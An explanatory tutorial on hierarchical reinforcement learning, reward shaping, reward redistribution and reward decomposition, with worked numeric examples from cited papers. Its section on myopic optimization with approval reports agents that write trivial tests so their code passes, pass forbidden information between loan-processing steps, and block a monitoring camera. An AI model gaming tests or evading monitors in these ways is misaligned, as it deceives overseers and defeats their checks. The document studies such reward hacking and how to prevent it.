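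Returning to the top level after every action only works if the agent has good values for states in the middle of a subtask, which it doesn't need if it always finishes each subtask. Dietterich warns that an agent that trains entirely with the hierarchy and then suddenly drops it will do quite badly. He therefore phased the change in, first letting the taxi take up to 500 actions before returning to the top level, then lowering this limit by 10 after each trial until it reached 1. Performance dipped during the change and then recovered quickly. The agent also has to compare all the routes after every action, which takes more computation than carrying on with a subtask.

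Reconsidering doesn't always recover all that was lost. Dietterich also used a ten-by-ten maze from Kaelbling's work, in which the agent travels between landmarks on its way to a random goal. In one case, the route through the landmarks takes 18 moves and the direct route takes 10. By reconsidering at every step, the agent could head for a landmark and change course before reaching it. This saved about one move per trip on average, but flat Q-learning eventually found routes about one move shorter still.

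The agent may have learned to choose subtasks on the assumption that it would have to finish them. Liu and Jing (2026), in *On Semi-Markov Suboptimality in Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning*, separate the loss from finishing every subtask from the loss due to training on that assumption. They constructed a small gridworld with a reward of −1 per step and calculated the exact expected return for each combination, leaving the policies inside the subtasks unchanged:

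| The agent learned to choose subtasks that it | Return if it finishes each subtask | Return if it reconsiders every step |
|---|---|---|
| would have to finish | −12 | −11 |
| could drop at any step | −14 | −8 |

Letting the agent reconsider a subtask partway through saves only one step if it still chooses subtasks as it did before. It saves another three if the agent also learns which subtasks to choose when it can drop them. The −14 shows that the agent shouldn't change its training alone, because it may then choose subtasks that are good bets only if it can drop them.

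They also tested the idea in a four-room gridworld, where a random event sometimes replaces the agent's move. The agent used options it had learned itself. With eight options and a one-in-three chance of slipping to a random neighbouring square, it took an average of 28.9 steps when it finished each option, 23.4 when it reconsidered its choice of option at every step, and 16.8 when it was also trained for reconsidering. When the random event could move the agent to any free square, the averages were 131.3, 104.8 and 69.1. The order of the averages was the same in all twelve settings they tried, although some averages varied widely between runs.

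The gains were less consistent in simulated robots. Reconsidering raised the success rate from 49.1% to 72.1% on one task but by only about two to three percentage points on three others. Training for reconsideration raised the return of a running robot by 0.5% with two options and 7.4% with eight, and both gains are small compared with the variation between runs. Liu and Jing also found that agents did worse when they reconsidered at every step from the start of training, presumably because they rarely followed a subtask long enough to discover anything. This agrees with Dietterich's decision to phase the change in.

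Reconsidering can also do harm in a deep hierarchy. Dietterich sketches a proof that it never lowers the expected return if the learned values are correct. Liu and Jing's narrower guarantee requires that the agent's choice of subtasks was already optimal without reconsidering, and that the hierarchy either has only two levels or gives the lower subtasks no choices that the top one lacks. In their example with more levels, reconsidering becomes worse than carrying on when the lower subtasks do have such choices.

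### Does a single exit remove the problem?

In the two-room maze, the robot went wrong because the Exit subtask could end at either of two doors with different values. Dietterich remarks that nobody had noticed the problem before because earlier work used subtasks with a single end state. With a single end state, the problem doesn't arise if there is no discounting and the agent is sure to reach that state. Every route then leads to the same end value, so the route with the most partial reward also has the highest total.

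With a discount, the agent can also lose return by arriving late. Suppose γ = 0.9 and a room's only exit leads to a state worth 10. The direct route takes one step and earns no reward on the way. A detour takes three steps and earns a reward of 1 on the first.

| Route | Partial reward | Discounted end value | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct, one step | 0 | 0.9 × 10 = 9 | 9 |
| Detour, three steps | 1 | 0.729 × 10 = 7.29 | 8.29 |

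An agent that maximises only partial reward takes the detour and loses 0.71. Dietterich's usual pseudo-reward of 0 for a goal state doesn't help, because it adds nothing to either route. Without discounting, the detour would total 11 and the other route 10, so the agent would be right to take the detour.

As with the coffee robot, a rough end value is enough, because the direct route is better whenever the exit is worth more than about 5.85. But the designer still has to include one. If the room instead gave a reward of 0.5 at every step, an agent that ignored the end value would stay for ever and get a total of 5, even though it could get more than 9 by leaving at once.

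Even without a discount, a single exit has to mean a single *state*. A taxi that always stops at the same square may arrive with a full or empty tank, and these states can have very different values.

### Subtasks that keep the original reward

Many methods for creating subtasks don't use the partial reward. For instance, the subtask may be to reach a doorway by the shortest path, regardless of the original rewards along that path. In *Reward-Respecting Subtasks for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Sutton, Machado and colleagues (2022) propose keeping the original reward throughout the subtask and adding an end value when it stops. The end value is the agent's estimate of the stopping state's value in the main task, plus a bonus for one feature of that state.

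They assume that the agent estimates the value of a state as a weighted sum of its features. If xⱼ(s) is how strongly feature j is present in state s and wⱼ is its weight, the estimate is the sum of wⱼxⱼ(s) over all features. The end value for the subtask of attaining feature i is

zᵢ(s) = Σⱼ wⱼxⱼ(s) + (w̄ᵢ − wᵢ)xᵢ(s)

The formula replaces wᵢ, the current weight of feature i, with an optimistic bonus weight w̄ᵢ, which is one of the highest values that wᵢ takes over time. If the feature is "being in the hallway", the agent gets the bonus only for stopping in the hallway, and the other end states keep their ordinary estimated values.

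The agent learns an option by solving the subtask, which here includes learning when to stop. It then learns a model of the option, which predicts how much reward the option collects and where it ends. With this model, the agent can plan many steps ahead in a single calculation.

The first test was a gridworld with two rooms joined by a hallway. The agent starts in one room and receives 1 for reaching a goal in the other, with γ = 0.99. A grey area between the start and the hallway gives −1 for every step inside it. The best policy goes round this area and has a return of about 0.84. An option that takes the shortest path to the hallway goes through the grey area, while one that keeps the original reward goes round it.

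Sutton and colleagues then gave a planner accurate models of the four moves and one of these options, and counted the look-ahead calculations it needed. The planner found the best policy in every case. It needed far fewer calculations with the option that kept the original reward than with the moves alone. With the shortest-path option, it needed more than with the moves alone, possibly because it had to consider the option in every state even though the option was seldom part of a good route.

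### Why the end value shouldn't be exact

The previous section showed that a subtask leads to the best overall solution if its end value is the true value of the state. Adding a bonus makes the end value wrong, but Sutton and colleagues explain that without one, the subtask would be almost the same problem as the main task, and solving it would probably teach the agent nothing new. The bonuses make the subtasks different from the main task and from one another. They also prepare the agent for changes. If the hallway is only sometimes valuable, an agent that has already learned a good way to get there can use it as soon as the hallway becomes valuable again.

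The bonus distorts the subtask. If the detour in the single-exit example takes two steps instead of three, it is worth 1 + 0.81 × 10 = 9.1, slightly more than the 9 for the direct route. If a bonus then raises the end value from 10 to 20, the detour is worth 17.2 and the direct route 18, so the agent wrongly learns the direct route.

This need not lower the agent's final return, because the bonus affects only how it learns the option. The model it plans with contains the original rewards and no bonus, and the planner can still choose single moves wherever they are better. Dietterich cites a proof by Sutton, Precup and Singh that an agent with both options and single actions still converges to the optimal policy. He adds that the options may slow it down. (Some kinds of bonus never change which policy is best, even when they are part of the agent's reward, as the next section explains.)

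The size of the bonus still affects how useful the option is. In the two-room gridworld, a bonus weight of 1 led to an option that avoided the grey area. With a weight of 100, the agent learned to take the shortest path through the grey area, because reaching the hallway one step sooner is worth almost a full point, so saving time can outweigh the penalties. A weight of 10 led to behaviour in between, and planning with that option was still fast. With a weight of 0.1, the option mostly headed for the goal, and planning was fastest at first but slower later.

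Sutton and colleagues also compared four kinds of options in a larger, four-room gridworld where each move went in the intended direction only two times in three. The planner was fastest with options that kept the original reward and added a bonus for one of the four hallways. Shortest-path options came second. Eigenoptions, which an algorithm derives from how the states connect without using the reward, came third. Options from option-critic, which learns them directly from the main task's reward, came last.

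The planner using only single moves started slowly but ended slightly ahead of all four. According to the paper, this final difference may not be significant, because the figures are the planner's own estimates of value rather than measured returns. Either way, the experiment shows that good options make planning faster, not that they lead to a better final policy.

The poor result for option-critic is informative because its options also respect the original reward but have no separate end values. Option-critic rarely produced four distinct and useful options, and some looked like random behaviour in most of the building. Sutton and colleagues take this as support for using end values that differ from the estimated ones. They also point to another cause. Option-critic learns accurate values only for the states its options usually visit, while their planner updated states from all over the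 building.

### Finding subtasks automatically

In the hand-made examples above, a person had noticed that the doors or the passenger mattered. Other methods find subtasks automatically, and Klissarov and colleagues sort these by where the agent gets its information. Some use the agent's own experience, for example by looking for bottlenecks such as doorways. Others extract skills from recorded data. The newest use large language models, which can give feedback on the agent's behaviour, write a subtask's payoff rule as code, or choose the actions themselves.

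Researchers still don't agree on what makes a good subtask. Klissarov and colleagues judge subtasks by what they help with, such as exploring, working out which decisions led to a result, or transferring skills to new problems. A subtask that is good for one of these can be useless for another. Sutton and colleagues use a narrower test, counting an option as useful if it is the best choice in at least one state when the agent plans. With their bonuses, finding subtasks becomes a matter of finding features worth attaining, but they chose the hallway features themselves.

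*Going Beyond State-Reaching* (2026) addresses part of that gap. It points out that earlier methods often use a state the agent has seen before as a subtask and train the agent to recreate every detail of it. In a video game, that could include the position of an enemy that has nothing to do with picking up a key. The paper's method also learns which features matter for each subgoal, so the agent succeeds once those features are right, whatever the rest of the screen looks like. The paper reports better results than both flat learning and a version that matches the whole image, in tests on a gridworld with keys and locked doors, a taxi problem with image inputs, and *Montezuma's Revenge*, an Atari game with rare rewards.

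Whichever method the agent uses, it has to reuse the subtasks often enough to make up for the time it took to find them. Suppose an agent needs 100,000 steps to find and learn a set of subtasks, which then save it 5,000 steps on each new task. After twenty new tasks, it has saved as many steps as it used to find and learn the subtasks.

Comparisons between methods can leave out the experience needed to learn options and their models. In Sutton and colleagues' two-room gridworld, which has just 72 squares, the agent moved at random for 50,000 steps to learn its models before the planning test began, though about 20,000 would have been enough for near-optimal planning. The figures for planning speed exclude both these steps and the experience the agent needed to learn the option.

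## When does rewarding partial progress leave the goal unchanged?

A designer wants an agent to learn to drive round a race track. Crossing the finish line brings a reward of 10 and ends the episode, but an untrained agent hardly ever gets that far, so she adds a bonus of 1 for passing a checkpoint. The agent can first pass the checkpoint on its fifth step, and by driving in a tight circle it can pass it again every four steps. With γ = 0.99, circling for ever is worth

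γ⁴ + γ⁸ + γ¹² + … = γ⁴/(1 − γ⁴) ≈ 24

Crossing the finish line earns a reward of at most 10, and collecting one bonus on the way adds less than 1. Under the new reward function, the best policy never finishes the race.

Randløv and Alstrøm (1998) ran into the same problem in *Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping*. In their first experiments, they rewarded an agent for riding towards a goal but didn't penalise it for riding away. The agent rode in circles around its starting point, with a radius of 20–50 metres, and collected the reward whenever it headed towards the goal.

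Klassen's (2016) lecture slides, *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, illustrate the mistake with a row of four positions leading to a goal. Each move gives a reward of −1, reaching the goal gives 100, and there is no discounting. If the designer adds 3 to every forward move, a step forward and a step back give 2 − 1 = 1, so the agent can collect unlimited reward by going back and forth. If the designer also subtracts 3 from every backward move, the same round trip gives 2 − 4 = −2, the same as with no bonuses.

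### Potential-based shaping

Adding extra rewards to guide an agent's learning is called reward shaping. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, worked out which extra rewards are always safe. The designer gives each state s a number Φ(s), its potential. When the agent moves from s to s′, it receives the original reward plus the bonus

F(s, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

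Their theorem is that this bonus leaves the set of optimal policies unchanged, whatever potentials the designer chooses.

To see why, add up the discounted bonuses over the first three steps:

[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + γ²[γΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)] = γ³Φ(s₃) − Φ(s₀)

When the discounted bonuses are added up, the potential of each intermediate state appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so it cancels. After T steps, only γᵀΦ(s_T) − Φ(s₀) remains. If the task goes on forever and the potentials are bounded, the first term shrinks to zero. The second depends only on the starting state. The bonus therefore lowers the return of every policy by the same Φ(s₀) and does not change which policy is best.

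On the race track, the designer could give the checkpoint a potential of 1 and everywhere else a potential of 0. Driving onto the checkpoint then brings a bonus of 0.99. Driving off it one step later brings −1, which is discounted to −0.99 at the moment of arrival. The two cancel, so the agent gets no net bonus from circling through the checkpoint repeatedly.

The coffee robot can get early feedback in the same way. Suppose its potential is 5 while it holds a cup and 0 otherwise, with γ = 0.9 as before:

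| Step | Original reward | Bonus | Bonus after discounting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Move to the kitchen | −1 | 0 | 0 |
| Pick up a cup | −1 | 4.5 − 0 = 4.5 | 4.05 |
| Move halfway along the long route | −1 | 4.5 − 5 = −0.5 | −0.41 |
| Move to the lab | −1 | 4.5 − 5 = −0.5 | −0.36 |
| Put the cup down | 10 | 0 − 5 = −5 | −3.28 |

The bonuses add up to zero, so the run is still worth 3.12. But the robot now gets a positive signal at the second step instead of the fifth.

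The table also shows that the robot loses 0.5 for each step on which it just keeps holding the cup. Gradual progress can be penalised too. *Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (Müller and Kudenko, 2025) shows that, if potentials are positive, the bonus for an improvement is negative when the improvement is less than (1 − γ)/γ times the current potential. With γ = 0.9, a step that raises the potential from 5 to 5.5 gets a bonus of −0.05. This discourages a good step at first, but the agent will still find the best policy eventually because the intermediate potentials cancel when the bonuses are summed.

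### Choosing the potential

The bonus doesn't change which policy is best, so it is useful only if it helps the agent find that policy sooner. Wiewiora, in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent*, compares two agents: one receives the bonus and starts with a value estimate of zero for every action, and the other receives no bonus but starts with an estimate of Φ(s) for every action in state s. Given the same experience, the two agents make the same updates, and under many ways of choosing actions they behave identically, so the potential acts as a first guess at the values. Bahrpeyma (2026), in *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*, warns against assuming that this equivalence also holds for neural networks, since the proof is for agents that keep a separate estimate for each state and action.

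The best potential for a state is its true value. For the coffee robot in the kitchen with a cup, that value is 6.2. The first move of the long way then earns a shaped reward of −1 + 0.9 × 8 − 6.2 = 0. The short cut earns −0.9 on average, because taking it is worth 5.3 in total, which is 0.9 less than 6.2. Every optimal action has an expected shaped reward of zero and every other action has a negative one, so even a robot that considered only its next reward would choose correctly.

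As with end values, the designer would need to solve the task before she could write down the true values. But mistakes matter less with a potential. A wrong end value for a subtask may lead the agent to finish in the wrong state and never make up the loss. A bad potential only slows learning, because the agent has to give the bonus back later, which leaves the best policy unchanged for an agent that takes all later rewards into account.

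Ng and colleagues based their potentials on rough estimates. One of their test problems, as Klassen describes it, was a grid in which each move cost 1 and went where the agent intended about 80% of the time. They divided the distance to the goal by 0.8 to allow for failed moves, and used minus the result as the potential. In another problem, the agent had to collect four numbered flags in order before going to the goal. The potential was −(5 − n − 0.5)t/5, where t is the estimated number of steps from start to finish and n is the number of subgoals reached so far. With t = 40, collecting the first flag raises the potential from −36 to −28, a bonus of 8 without discounting. The agent can't collect the same flag again, because the state records which flags it has.

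Even perfect potentials don't guarantee quick learning. Müller and Kudenko used the true values as potentials in a 25-by-25 grid and varied the agent's initial estimates. When every estimate started at 1 or at −1, the agent failed to settle on a good route within 100,000 training steps. If the estimates start too high, the agent has to try every action before it can tell which is best, and if they start too low, it tends to repeat whatever it tried first. Starting at zero worked much better, although performance took a while to become stable.

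A designer can also revise the potentials during training. Bahrpeyma credits Devlin and Kudenko (2012) with showing that the theorem still holds if the agent loses the same amount on leaving a state as it gained on arriving there. Suppose a state's potential rises from 5 to 7 just after the agent enters it. The agent must then lose 5 on leaving, since losing 7 would leave a loss that doesn't cancel. This matters for any system that estimates progress with a model that is still learning.

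Potentials can depend on the action as well as the state, which lets a designer recommend particular actions. The leftover term is then Φ(s, a), which can differ between actions in the same state, so the agent has to add it back before comparing them (*Useful Policy Invariant Shaping from Arbitrary Advice*, 2020).

### In what sense is the condition necessary?

Ng and colleagues also proved a converse. Apart from rescaling all rewards by a positive factor, any change that isn't potential-based may make a worse policy look best, unless the designer knows more about the problem.

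The reason is easiest to see without discounting. Suppose the bonuses add up to 3 on one route between two states and 2 on another. If the original rewards favour the second route by 0.5, the bonuses make the agent choose the first instead. To prevent such reversals in every possible problem, the bonuses must have the same total on all routes between any two states. The total then depends only on where the agent starts and stops, so each bonus is a difference of potentials.

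Bonuses that don't come from a potential can still be harmless in a particular problem. If the designer of the race track lowers the checkpoint bonus to 0.1, circling for ever is worth about 2.4. On a track that takes 20 steps to finish, crossing the line is worth 8.3, so the agent finishes. On a track that takes 200 steps, crossing the line is worth only 1.4, so the agent circles instead. The designer therefore needs to know the length of the track to tell whether the small bonus is safe, but she wouldn't need to know it if she used a potential.

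### Where an episode ends

The term γᵀΦ(s_T) shrinks to zero in an endless task, but not when an episode ends after T steps. *On the Sample Efficiency of Abstractions and Potential-Based Reward Shaping* (2024) points out that the agent's policy affects which state comes last, so this term can affect which policy is best.

Suppose the race stops after a fixed number of steps, with no discounting, and the designer gives the spot just in front of the finish line a potential of 12. An agent that parks there until time runs out keeps the 12, while one that crosses the line gives it back and gets a reward of 10, so parking becomes the better policy.

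The usual remedy is to set the potential to zero wherever an episode ends, so that the last step subtracts the whole bonus. Müller and Kudenko stress that this includes episodes that a timer cuts short. In the race, the parked agent would then lose its 12 when time ran out and finish with zero.

The same rule explains why a constant bonus can be dangerous. Adding 1 to every reward is equivalent to giving every state a potential of 1/(γ − 1), which is −100 when γ = 0.99. In an endless task, the bonus leaves the goal unchanged. On the race track, the end state would also need a potential of −100, but the rule requires it to be zero. An agent that never finishes collects bonuses with a discounted total of 100, which gives it an incentive to stay on the track.

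*Exploiting Multiple Abstractions in Episodic RL via Reward Shaping* (2023) notes that if the final potential is zero and the only original reward is for reaching the goal, every episode that misses the goal gets the same total reward, however close it came. To speed up learning, the paper's method keeps non-zero potentials at the end of episodes and gives up the guarantee that the goal stays unchanged.

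### Moving a reward without changing the total

Reward redistribution gives the agent earlier feedback without adding a bonus. It moves a late reward to the steps that caused it, while keeping the total for each episode the same. The best-known method is RUDDER, which Arjona-Medina and colleagues introduced in 2019. As Shoaeinaeini and Harrison (2026) describe it in *Skill-Latent Rewards*, a neural network learns to predict the final return from the episode so far, and steps that change the prediction receive a share of the reward.

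For example, suppose an agent gets a reward of 10 for opening a door at the end of an episode, and it can do this only if it picked up a key near the start. The network predicts a return of 4 at first, because agents often miss the key:

| What happens | Prediction afterwards | Redistributed reward |
|---|---|---|
| The agent picks up the key | 9 | 5 |
| It walks to the door | 9 | 0 |
| It opens the door | 10 | 1 |

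These rewards add up to 6, which is the original 10 minus the first prediction of 4. If the agent leaves the key behind, the prediction falls to 0 and the agent gets −4, which is again 4 less than the original total. Adding a reward of 4 at the start of every episode would restore both totals but would not change the agent's choices.

This is almost the same calculation as in potential-based shaping. With no discount, with the predicted return as the potential and with zero potential at the end, shaping gives the same 5, 0 and 1. On the last step, the original reward of 10 minus the previous prediction of 9 leaves 1. Redistribution therefore preserves the best policy for the same reason, but only if the final prediction matches the actual return. If the network predicts 10 after a failed episode, the agent gets full credit for failing. (Its predictions may also depend on earlier events that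 the current state doesn't record. The agent then needs some memory of those events to learn from the new rewards.)

Discounting breaks the guarantee if the designer preserves only the undiscounted total reward. Suppose γ = 0.9, plan A brings 10 on the fifth step and plan B brings 7 on the first. Plan A is worth 0.9⁴ × 10 = 6.56, which is less than plan B's 7. If the first step of plan A caused its reward, redistribution moves the 10 to that step, and plan A is now worth more than plan B. The best policy has changed even though each plan's undiscounted total is the same. To preserve plan A's discounted value, the designer would have to shrink the 10 to 6.56 when she moves it.

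The guarantee also applies only to the reward that the method redistributes. Shoaeinaeini and Harrison have a language model write a reward formula for each subgoal, such as picking up a key or opening a door, and then redistribute that reward instead of the environment's. Keeping the total of the model's reward unchanged does not ensure that the best policy for the original task remains the best. In their tests on small grid puzzles with keys and locked doors, the method learned faster and more reliably than RUDDER or an agent that received only the environment's reward. On one puzzle, using three subgoals (pick up the key, open the door, reach the goal) worked better than using five, which added walking to the key and to the door.

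### Rewards for steps and rewards for outcomes

People who train language models distinguish between outcome rewards and process rewards. An outcome reward depends only on the result, such as whether a program passes its tests. A process reward scores the steps along the way. Process rewards give the agent more information about where it went right or wrong, but they can reinforce steps that don't help.

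Suppose a model checks each line of a proof and gives every sound line a reward of 0.9. A good proof of 8 lines gets 7.2, while the same proof padded to 20 lines with true but pointless remarks gets 18. This is the checkpoint problem again. The designer could instead reward each line for how much it changes the estimated chance that the proof will succeed. A pointless line then earns nothing because it doesn't change that chance. She could also divide the score for a complete answer among its tokens, the short pieces of text that a language model produces one at a time, while keeping the total the same. Bahrpeyma describes a method by Chan and colleagues (2024) that does this.

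Robots that carry out long tasks raise the same problem, and several studies from 2026 use a language model to help divide up the task and measure progress. In *Progress Reward Model for Reinforcement Learning via Large Language Models*, Zhang, Gao and colleagues (2026) asked GPT-4o to split a task into subtasks and write code that measures overall progress. They used this measure as a potential and added a separate bonus for success. They tested the method on simulated robot-arm tasks with five random seeds, using the same learning algorithm and settings for every method they compared. The competing methods used a language model to plan, a language model and human feedback to write rewards, or rewards written by experts. On two of the hardest tasks, picking an object out of a hole and standing a peg upright, the new method succeeded almost every time, while the competing methods succeeded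 in less than 15% of attempts.

Their bonus has the form the theorem requires. However, the potential should be zero at the end of an episode, and a measure of progress is naturally highest at success. The reward formula makes no exception for the final step, so if an episode can stop with the robot at 90% progress, the robot keeps some credit for a failed attempt. This is unlikely to matter if the success bonus is large enough. In any case, the experiments measured actual success, so the improvement doesn't depend on whether the guarantee holds exactly.

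Yin, Woo and colleagues (2026), in *STRUCTRL*, reward completed subtasks instead of changes in progress. Claude Opus 4.8 divides each instruction into subtasks that a simulator can check, and works out which must come first. When the robot packs a lunch, for instance, it gets nothing for closing the box until the food is inside. Each subtask brings a reward only once per attempt, so the robot can't collect it repeatedly. The reward is also larger if the robot works quickly:

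reward = 0.6 / (1 + T/T_d)

Here T is the time since the last rewarded subtask, and T_d is the average time in human demonstrations. Completing the whole task adds another 2 to the reward.

The experiments started from two robot models already trained on human demonstrations, and each training method got the same amount of further practice. On 16 kitchen tasks, the first model succeeded 38.6% of the time before this practice, 41.5% after practice with the best competing reinforcement-learning method, and 49.1% after practice with the new rewards. The second model reached 45.8% with the new rewards and 41.9% with the best competitor. On ten shorter tabletop tasks, where success rates were already above 90%, the new rewards beat the best competitor by 4.2 and 2.2 percentage points. Most of the first model's improvement came from rewarding verified subtasks, and the rules about order and speed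 added a little more.

This bonus doesn't meet the theorem's condition, because the robot keeps the reward for each subtask. Rewarding each subtask only once stops the robot from repeating it endlessly for more reward, but the bonus can still favour a worse policy. Suppose a task has four subtasks. A robot that works at the speed of the demonstrations gets 0.3 for each, or 1.2 in all, while one that works twice as fast gets 0.4 for each, or 1.6. If the faster robot sometimes knocks an object out of place after being rewarded for placing it, it may complete all four subtasks and still fail the task. Without discounting, the faster robot would have the higher return as long as its success rate was less than 20 percentage points below the slower one's. Success rates rose on the tasks Yin and colleagues tried, which suggests that this wasn't a serious problem there.

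Another common approach rewards the robot at every step for being close to the goal. *GORDON* (Protopapa, Buoso and colleagues, 2026) learns such a reward from video demonstrations of the task. The system represents each scene by its objects and the distances between them, ignoring the robot. It penalises the robot at each step for how far the scene is from the goal, and adds a bonus when the goal seems to have been reached. On four long simulated tasks, the average success rate was 74.4%, about 35 percentage points above the best competing learned method and 25 above a reward the researchers engineered by hand.

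A penalty for distance at every step isn't a difference of potentials either. Suppose a robot has ten steps left and can leave the scene at distance 1, scoring −10. To finish properly, it must first take a misplaced object out of a box, which makes the scene look less like the goal. The distances are then 6, 5, 2 and 0 for the remaining steps, scoring −13. Unless finishing earns a large enough bonus, the robot scores higher by leaving the scene as it is. Protopapa and colleagues reduce this risk by looking for sudden changes in the learned reward, splitting the task at those points, and training a separate policy with its own goal for each part. The 74.4% therefore reflects both the reward and the split, so we can't infer from it how well the reward would work alone.

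Wiewiora's result suggests that it is safer to use a model's estimates of progress only as the agent's initial values. *Generalizable Dense Reward for Long-Horizon Robotic Tasks* (Yong, Sheng and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar method. A vision-language model, which takes in images as well as text, judges the robot's progress for the first 200,000 steps of a 50-million-step training run. The robot uses these judgements to initialise its value estimates, and training then continues without the model. Errors in the judgements can slow learning, but they don't stay in the payoff rule.

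Such errors happen when, for example, a model mistakenly detects an object and gives progress scores like 0.1, 0.1, 0.9, 0.2, 0.2. Since Yong and colleagues reward only progress beyond the previous best score, the false 0.9 would prevent any reward for real progress until the score passed it. They therefore compare each score with its neighbours and discard isolated peaks. In the main part of training, they also reward the robot at every step for being confident in its choice of action. That reward isn't potential-based and could encourage the robot to linger in familiar situations, although they give more weight to the reward for success. Their method improved success rates by up to 56 percentage points over the original robot model. Compared with the best existing ways of training that model further, the gain was at most 5% on familiar kinds of task and 10% on unfamiliar ones.

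### Shortening the horizon on purpose

All these methods keep the agent's long horizon and try to give it earlier feedback. *MONA* ("myopic optimization with non-myopic approval"; Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025) shortens the horizon instead. At each step, the agent receives its immediate reward, r₁, plus a score, A, from an overseer who judges how good the action is likely to be in the long run. Training maximises this sum for each step separately, so the agent chooses the action with the highest r₁ + A, whereas an ordinary agent chooses the one with the highest r₁ + γV(s₁).

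The score takes the place of the end value in a subtask that lasts one step. If the overseer always gave exactly γV(s₁), the agent would behave optimally. Farquhar and colleagues use human judgement here, even when an ordinary agent could learn better values from experience, because an agent with a long horizon can discover early actions that make later rewards easier to get in ways the designer never intended. An agent that doesn't receive credit for those later rewards has no incentive to learn such plans.

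One of their test environments involves a language model that first writes tests for a program and then writes the program. These invented numbers illustrate the problem, with a reward of 1 if the program passes the tests:

| Tests the agent writes | Chance that its program passes | Overseer's score for the tests |
|---|---|---|
| Thorough | 0.6 | 0.9 |
| Trivial | 1 | 0.2 |
| Thorough, in a style the overseer doesn't know | 0.8 | 0.5 |

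An agent that maximises its total reward writes trivial tests, because its program is then sure to pass them. The myopic agent writes thorough tests, because only the overseer's score counts at that step. When it later writes the program, it tries to pass whatever tests it has.

In one of the other two environments, a language model handles loan applications in two steps, and it can use the first to pass along information that it isn't supposed to use in the second. In the other, an agent in a gridworld can block a camera that monitors its work. In all three environments, ordinary reinforcement learning led the agent to exploit the reward over several steps, and myopic training with approval prevented this. The overseer didn't have to detect the exploit, because the agent had nothing to gain from setting it up.

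The unfamiliar tests in the last row of the table are also thorough, and they lead to a working program more often. The agent never learns to write them because the overseer doesn't recognise this. A designer's mistakes in a potential cancel out over the episode, but the overseer's mistakes become part of what the agent maximises, so the agent can plan ahead only as well as the overseer can judge its plans. The method also doesn't protect against an action that fools the overseer in a single step. The overseer has to score the tests before she sees the results, because if she gave higher scores to tests that the program later passed, the agent would again have a reason to write trivial ones.

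## Can reward be divided by component or skill instead of by time?

Yes, a designer can divide the reward into components, such as the cost of moving and the reward for delivery, and have a separate evaluator estimate the value of each. These values add up to the value of the whole if every evaluator judges the same policy. If each evaluator instead assumes the policy that would be best for its own component, the sum can be too high, and the agent may do nothing. A recent method for training language models divides a single reward among skills. It has a related problem, because the model's own grades affect how much its reward counts.

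### When component values add up

Suppose the reward at each step is the sum of two components. Under a fixed policy π, the expected value of a sum is the sum of the expected values, so

V(s; π) = V₁(s; π) + V₂(s; π)

This holds in unpredictable environments too, as long as both components use the same discount. This is why the coffee robot's costs and delivery reward added up to 3.12, the value of its run.

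The *best* values of the components don't add up in this way. If only the costs counted, the robot would stand still and get 0. If only the delivery counted, it would fetch the coffee and get 6.56. These also add up to 6.56, but no policy gets more than 3.12. In general,

max [V₁ + V₂] ≤ max V₁ + max V₂

because the right-hand side allows a different policy for each component. The two sides are equal only if one policy is best for both.

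### Two prizes

An overestimate would do no harm if it were the same for every action. But suppose an agent stands between two prizes, each worth 1. It can take either prize, which ends the episode, or wait, and the discount is 0.9. One evaluator counts only the left prize and the other only the right:

| Action | Left evaluator | Right evaluator | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Take the left prize | 1 | 0 | 1 |
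| Take the right prize | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Wait | 0.9 | 0.9 | 1.8 |

Each evaluator values waiting at 0.9 because it assumes the agent will take that evaluator's prize at the next step. They can't both be right, but the agent adds up their values and waits. At the next step the values are the same, so the agent waits forever and gets nothing.

*Multi-Advisor Reinforcement Learning* (Laroche, Fatemi and colleagues, 2017) calls a state like this an attractor. The agent waits whenever γ(r₁ + r₂) is larger than either prize. If the prizes are equal, this happens for any discount factor γ above 0.5. With γ = 0.9, the agent would wait even between prizes of 8 and 1, because waiting appears to be worth 8.1, so the cause is not indecision between equally good options. The agent could also wander forever among such states instead of standing still.

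Laroche and colleagues prove that attractors cannot occur if no evaluator ever rates an action as worse than losing a turn. This condition may hold for a scheduler whose every action advances some job without setting back the others. It seldom holds in navigation, where a step towards one goal often takes the agent further from another. Even without attractors, the agent may not find the best policy.

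### Evaluating the policy the agent follows

Russell and Zimdars (2003) had already described a solution in *Q-Decomposition for Reinforcement Learning Agents*. Each subagent has its own reward function and reports a value, called a Q-value, for every possible action to a central arbitrator. The arbitrator adds up the Q-values for each action and picks the action with the highest total. Russell and Zimdars found that this leads to the best overall policy if the subagents learn by a method called Sarsa, but not if they use Q-learning. Sarsa updates the value of an action using the action that the agent actually takes next, whereas Q-learning assumes that the next action will be the one the subagent itself rates highest. According to *Prioritized Soft Q-Decomposition for Lexicographic Reinforcement Learning* (2023), Russell and Zimdars named this mistake the "illusion of control".

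In the two-prize example, suppose both evaluators start with a value of 0.9 for waiting and switch to Sarsa, with each update replacing the old estimate completely. As long as the agent waits, each update multiplies both values by 0.9. After six updates, each value is 0.48 and their sum is 0.96, so the agent takes a prize, say the left one. If it later waits once more before taking the left prize, the left evaluator's value for waiting becomes 0.9 and the right evaluator's becomes 0. The sum, 0.9, is correct, and the agent goes back to taking the prize at once.

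Sarsa works here because both evaluators estimate the value of the same policy, so their values add up to the reward the agent can actually expect. Laroche and colleagues show that if every evaluator sees the full state and updates towards the arbitrator's best action, the sum of their updates is exactly the Q-learning update for the whole problem. If the evaluators see only parts of the state, learning may not converge. This is a limitation because ignoring irrelevant parts of the state is one of the main reasons to divide a problem. However, Russell and Zimdars report that much smaller state spaces are sufficient in some cases.

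The evaluators also become harder to reuse. If the right prize rises to 5, the agent goes right, and the left evaluator has to learn new values even though the left prize hasn't changed. Dietterich's MAXQ gave up some return so that a subtask could be solved independently of its context. Q-decomposition avoids that loss by making each evaluator's values depend on what the whole agent does.

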